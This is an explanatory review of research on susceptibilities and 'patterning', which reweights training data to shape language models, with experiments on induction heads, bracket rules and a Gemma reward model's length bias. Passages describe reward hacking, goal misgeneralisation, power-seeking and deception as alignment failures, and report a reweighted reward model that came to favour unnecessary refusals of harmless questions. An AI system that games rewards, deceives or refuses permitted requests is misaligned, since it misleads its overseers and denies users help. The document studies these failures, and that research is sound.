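The tokens in the fin come after other spacing tokens, as in the indentation of computer code. The number of preceding spaces tends to increase with distance from the body, and some tokens at the edge follow hundreds of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish and count spaces, possibly using many heads.

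UMAP can distort distances and create false clusters, so the shape of the fin is weak evidence on its own. The team varied UMAP's main setting, the number of neighbours it considers, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and disregarded any feature that did not appear every time. They also calculated the heads' average susceptibilities without UMAP and found that these changed with the number of preceding spaces. The fin is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP, but it represents a small part of the variation in the data. It does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, and each later component accounts for about 0.3% of the variance or less.

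The evidence for counting is weaker. In indented code, a run of spaces makes another space more likely, so the ordering might reflect the model's increasing confidence instead of a count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mechanistic explanation of the fin. A complete explanation would require identifying which heads carry the information and intervening on them, as researchers did for the nested-bracket connection. Wang and Murfet later retrained the model on altered data to remove the fin or produce another.

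The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also contribute to the fin's prominence. This model's tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often represents a run of spaces as many separate tokens. The tokenizer for the Pythia family of models has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a Pythia model has fewer long sequences of space tokens to track.

All four training runs produced a similar body, with the same types of token in similar places and a spacing fin. The fin detached from the body in only two of the runs, so the fin's final form was more consistent than its development. Wang and colleagues call the shared layout a "universal body plan", but their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the four runs used the same architecture and training data and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. They also caution that findings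 from such a small model may not apply to larger ones.

### Clusters in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), including Wang, extended the method to Pythia models in *Towards Spectroscopy*, which they presented at the ICML conference that year. They concentrated on the smallest of these models, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and measured 32 of its components on 780,000 tokens.

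They then used an algorithm, rather than the picture, to find structure. They subtracted each token's average susceptibility, which removes the component common to the whole model, and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The algorithm searched for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's links lead outside it. It removed each group it found and searched again, identifying 510 clusters in total.

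Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Pythia-14M's susceptibilities separate the opening bracket in $f(x)$ from the one in a multiple-choice label such as "(a)". Other clusters group different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a noun. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the team checked them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

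Gordon and colleagues also offer a theory of why the clusters form. They decompose the probabilities of the next token into patterns, or modes, using singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. Suppose there are three equally common contexts ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a line break always follows the second, and either may follow the third. The decomposition gives one mode for what the contexts share and another for the contrast between capital and line break, on which the ambiguous context has a weight of zero. In general, a token's susceptibilities are

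$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $s_{\alpha\beta}$ measures how far a pair of modes explains the token, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. This is a plausible explanation of the clusters, but nobody can compute the full set of modes for real text to check it.

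The team compared the clusters with the output of a separate method, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). To match, a feature had to be unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from the cluster. Most of the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features can describe one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster. A feature that is active on any bracket could also match a cluster of brackets with one particular use, so a match does not always confirm the finer distinction.

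The team also tested whether the loss landscape mattered at all. In Pythia-14M, the sampler's settings made the pull towards the trained weights 50 times as strong as the effect of a loss of $w^2$, so the samples might have reflected little except the pull. When the team repeated the analysis with the pull alone, they found 288 clusters instead of 510, and the clusters no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The loss landscape therefore does contribute information, although sampling without it still produced more than half as many clusters. The comparison would be especially useful in larger models, because Ji and colleagues found that a strong pull swamped the loss in Pythia-1B.

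The evidence from larger models is mixed. Gordon and colleagues tested whether the tokens in each Pythia-14M cluster were still close together in five models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They were much closer than random sets of tokens, which suggests that the patterns persist. This is a weak test, however, because a cluster often contains many copies of one token. A new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, and most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

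A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the smaller number probably reflects a limit of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and responses to many patterns may blur the clusters together. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since Baker and colleagues measured all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint for about $5,000. *Towards Spectroscopy* shows that susceptibilities can reveal hundreds of recognisable patterns in a model about five times the size of Wang's original one, but not that they reveal the more complex structure found only in larger models.

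## Choosing training data to shape a model, and what this offers alignment (2025–2026)

Researchers can also use susceptibilities in reverse, to look for data that would produce a desired response in a model. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), with Wang as sixth of eight authors, had already given a reason for wanting this in the position paper *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that solving AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure.

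### From data to generalisation

They argue that alignment methods shape a model's training data, the data shape its structure, and the structure determines how it generalises to unfamiliar inputs. Two models can therefore pass the same tests and still behave differently in new situations, so testing alone cannot establish that a model is safe.

The claim about alignment methods fits the ones Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response people prefer, both change what the model effectively learns from. Reinforcement learning is a more complicated case, as they acknowledge, because the model's own actions help to generate its data.

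There is good evidence that training data shape the structure a model develops, including Hoogland and Wang's finding that a small transformer learned common word sequences before induction. But data alone do not determine that structure. In a study by Li and colleagues that Wang and Murfet later built on, transformers learned one of two rules for classifying bracket sequences, depending partly on their architecture and random starting weights. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly but gave opposite answers on sequences left out of it.

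Those transformers also support the last part of the argument, that structure determines generalisation. In one sense this is trivially true, because a network's weights fix its output for every input. The useful claim is that researchers can find structures that let them predict how a model will generalise, and there is much less evidence for this in large models than in small ones.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' most specific worry is that a model might learn a simplified version of what its developers wanted, even when the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. This follows from the free-energy formula, in which a Bayesian learner can prefer a less accurate solution with a lower LLC until it has seen enough examples. Suppose the right behaviour has an LLC 10 higher than the simplified version's and reduces the loss by 0.1 on only one example in ten million. Its average advantage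 is $10^{-8}$, so the learner needs about 24 billion examples before it prefers the right behaviour. Rare but important cases are therefore most at risk.

Their main experimental support for this mechanism is a study in which transformers learning regression approached a simple solution before settling on a more complex one. In that study, however, the simple solution generalised while the complex one memorised the training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help generalisation as well as harm it.

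The paper also answers the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. Engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme temperatures and pressures. This comparison makes it plausible that AI will need a theory too, but doesn't show that SLT is the right one. Some critics think such understanding is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by pointing to recent progress in interpretability, but concede that the critics may be right about the degree of understanding that safety requires.

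They call interpretability "learning to read" and propose a matching science of "learning to write", which they name patterning.

### Inverting the susceptibility matrix

Wang and Murfet turned this proposal into a method in January 2026. In their summary for the ICML conference, they ask what "would have to be in the training data" for a network to learn a desired behaviour or structure.

Let $\mu$ be a list of measurements of the model's structure, such as LLC estimates, and let $h$ record how much each training example counts. The susceptibility matrix $\chi$ has a row for each measurement and a column for each example. Ignoring constant factors, small changes obey

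$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The left-hand equation predicts how a change in the data will affect the structure. The right-hand one takes a desired change in structure and gives a change in the data to produce it. There are usually far more examples than measurements, so many changes in the data would work equally well, and the pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ selects the smallest of them.

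Suppose a model could learn either solution A or solution B from two examples. Making the first example count more raises A's LLC at a rate of 2 and does not affect B's. The second example does the same for B. The rows of $\chi$ are then (2, 0) and (0, 2). To lower A's LLC by $e$ and raise B's by $e$, the target is $(-e, +e)$, and the equation gives

$$dh = \left(-\tfrac{e}{2},\ +\tfrac{e}{2}\right).$$

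The first example should count slightly less and the second slightly more. If a third example raised both LLCs at a rate of 1, its weight would not change, because it does not help separate the solutions. When the two rows are equally long as vectors, each example's change in weight is proportional to its susceptibility gap, Wang and Murfet's term for its susceptibility for B minus its susceptibility for A.

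This target favours A because a Bayesian learner gives more probability to the solution with the lower LLC when two solutions have equal loss. The loss terms in their free energies cancel, leaving only $\lambda \log n$. With 10,000 examples and LLCs of 10 and 12, the odds in favour of the first solution are roughly $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million to one, ignoring smaller terms.

However, networks are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the solutions Bayesian inference favours and those gradient descent finds "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Their retraining experiments partly test this hypothesis.

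### Retraining small models

Wang and Murfet began with the induction circuit in the three-million-weight language model. The second principal component of the model's susceptibilities contrasts this circuit with the other heads, so they changed how much the tokens at one end of that component counted in training. They weighted tokens strongly associated with repeated sequences at 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the usual amount and trained four models at each setting.

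With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly. Models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, whereas those trained normally had one or occasionally two. Suppressing repeated sequences also changed the susceptibilities for word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. All three altered weightings produced a higher loss on the original data.

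These results confirm the predicted direction of the effect, but a much simpler method might have achieved the same thing. Researchers already knew that the circuit continues repeated sequences, and Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with a rule that just searches for such sequences.

Their method also required a lot of compute. Measuring enough susceptibilities took the equivalent of 7.7 billion forward passes, each of which runs the model once on an example. This was about 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to improve with size, because training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to it. But this assumes that the number of measured examples stays fixed. Larger models train on more data, and measuring a constant share of it would remove the advantage.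 One of their suggestions is to train a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

In two further experiments, they edited the data by hand instead of using the equation. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the spacing fin in the UMAP picture disappeared and its tokens spread out towards the tail. When they instead replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the original data with runs of up to 50, a new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. These results show that susceptibilities reflect changes in the data that produce or remove a structure, but they don't test the inversion or settle whether the model counts spaces.

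The bracket task allowed a more demanding test. The model must decide whether a sequence such as "(()())" is correctly nested. Li and colleagues had left out of the training data every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of bracket. The excluded sequences show which rule it learned, since a counting model wrongly accepts them.

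Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in 30 of these models and looked for large gaps between nesting and counting models. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, and the measurements predicted that adding them would raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to break the nesting rule over much of their length. These had high susceptibilities in counting models. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more of each kind, put them in place of other incorrect sequences, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

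| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Observed effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with extra "almost nested" sequences learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences moved the models towards nesting, but they did this by making nesting simpler, not by making counting more complex as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a method that assumes very small ones.

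This is stronger evidence of control than the induction experiment, because both rules give the same answer on every added example. The new data changed how the models generalised without showing them the answers to the test. The evidence for the theory is weaker, since one of its two predictions about the LLC failed. The procedure also began with models that had already learned each rule. A developer trying to keep an unwanted goal out of a new AI system might not have a model that had already learned the alternative goal to measure.

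### Proposed uses in alignment

In an appendix, Wang and Murfet suggest that a preference for simple solutions may explain some alignment failures. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, an agent rewarded for finding cheese that is usually in a corner may learn to go to the corner instead. Another is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. This may happen because the scoring model has learned a simple proxy for quality, such as length. In both cases, patterning would mean finding training examples that make the unwanted solution more complex relative to the desired one.

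They also propose using patterning to limit dangerous structures directly. If power-seeking corresponds to an identifiable structure, developers could search for data that prevent that structure from forming. Their example of a constraint for honesty is that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". Such targets are hard to write, because a model with no response to deception might also fail to recognise when someone was lying to it. The constraint would have to separate recognising deception from practising it.

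Wang and Murfet acknowledge that specifying desirable structures is not trivial, but think it may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They call all these applications "prospective", and their experiments did not involve deception, power-seeking or an agent with goals.

### Correcting a reward model

Of these problems, reward hacking came closest to a practical test. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted responses, partly because the responses people preferred in the training data tend to be longer. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters.

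They trained it on 74,508 pairs of responses, each with one marked as better, and tested it on a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Easy comparisons, the better response is longer or more heavily formatted, while in the Hard comparisons the worse response is. Normal comparisons match the two for style. A model that relies on style will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Wang and colleagues measured how each training pair affected the expected loss on the three sets. Their target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The weight of pair $j$ was then

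$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\left(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu\right)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi$ is the estimated susceptibility matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the better and worse responses, a step they call a heuristic. They then retrained the model from the same starting point. A finer target used 15 losses, one for each difficulty level in five subject areas. The results below are average accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

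| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The simpler target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 percentage points and cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45.2 points to 17.0. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the model became less biased but no better at judging responses in general. The improvement was 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for computer code.

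The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Its best reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, on a different model, so the two methods look comparable on this measure. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting pairs by length alone. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but reduced Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 9.4 points. They had not tuned this baseline, and a milder weighting might have done better. Collecting more data can raise Hard accuracy much further. The best model in the Skywork-V2 series, whose developers selected tens of millions of preference pairs, scores 93.5%.

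The simpler target had a serious side effect on RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where answering is better than refusing. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard. The 15-loss target nearly eliminated the drop but reduced performance on RewardBench 2 more.

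This demonstration is useful because the researchers could find the cause of a failure in the data and confirm it by retraining. It also shows that targets need to be chosen carefully, because an apparently reasonable instruction to rely less on style made the model much worse at recognising when a refusal was unnecessary.

The study removes several limits of the earlier work. It applies patterning to a practical problem in a model about 3,000 times larger, and it takes the training weights directly from the inverted matrix, whereas in the bracket task Wang and Murfet had used the measurements to guide them in writing new examples. It also needs only a benchmark that exposes the bias, not a finished model of the desired kind. The amount of computation is still an obstacle, since the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. But the same weights improved Hard accuracy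 by 16.0 points in a Gemma model of two billion parameters and 13.6 points in one of 27 billion, so developers might be able to take the measurements on a small model and reuse the weights on larger ones. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family.

Wang and Murfet had distinguished patterning from ordinary data selection because it targeted internal structure and not just performance. Here, however, the target was benchmark performance, averaged over weights near the trained model. Wang and colleagues argue that such averages reflect how the model computes its scores, but they did not identify a structure responsible for the bias or show that it had changed. The proposed explanation of reward hacking is also untested, because they did not check whether the length shortcut has a lower LLC than a better judgement of quality.

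It is also unclear how much the result depends on SLT. The sampler's pull towards the trained weights was about 83 times as strong as the effect of a loss of $w^2$. When the pull dominates, the samples spread almost equally in every direction, and a susceptibility mostly measures whether a training pair and the benchmark push the model's weights in the same direction. Simpler methods can estimate that. Comparing the method with sampling from the pull alone, or with influence functions (an established way to estimate the effect of individual examples), would help settle the question.

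The evaluation has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. More importantly, they did not use the corrected reward model to train a chatbot. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which penalising length during RLHF shortened a model's responses but also made it overconfident and less accurate on factual questions. Patterning changes the reward model's training data and might avoid this, but testing that would require training a chatbot with the corrected model.

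### Choosing targets and the risk to capabilities

By September 2026, Wang had moved to Resolution, a new non-profit that Timaeus's leaders founded with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. In its launch post, Resolution acknowledges that SLT might provide "the knobs" for influencing a model's behaviour but not determine what that behaviour should be. It hopes that other research will help with this, particularly scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge.

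Choosing training data in this way could also make AI systems more capable. When Timaeus launched in 2023, it acknowledged that fundamental progress in SLT or developmental interpretability might speed up AI capabilities, and said it was seeking advice from other alignment researchers. Patterning makes this concern more concrete because the equation applies to useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. The induction circuit that Wang and Murfet strengthened is a capability, although the models with the stronger circuit had a higher loss on the original data. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, but only after reviewing whether a result could also be used for harm.
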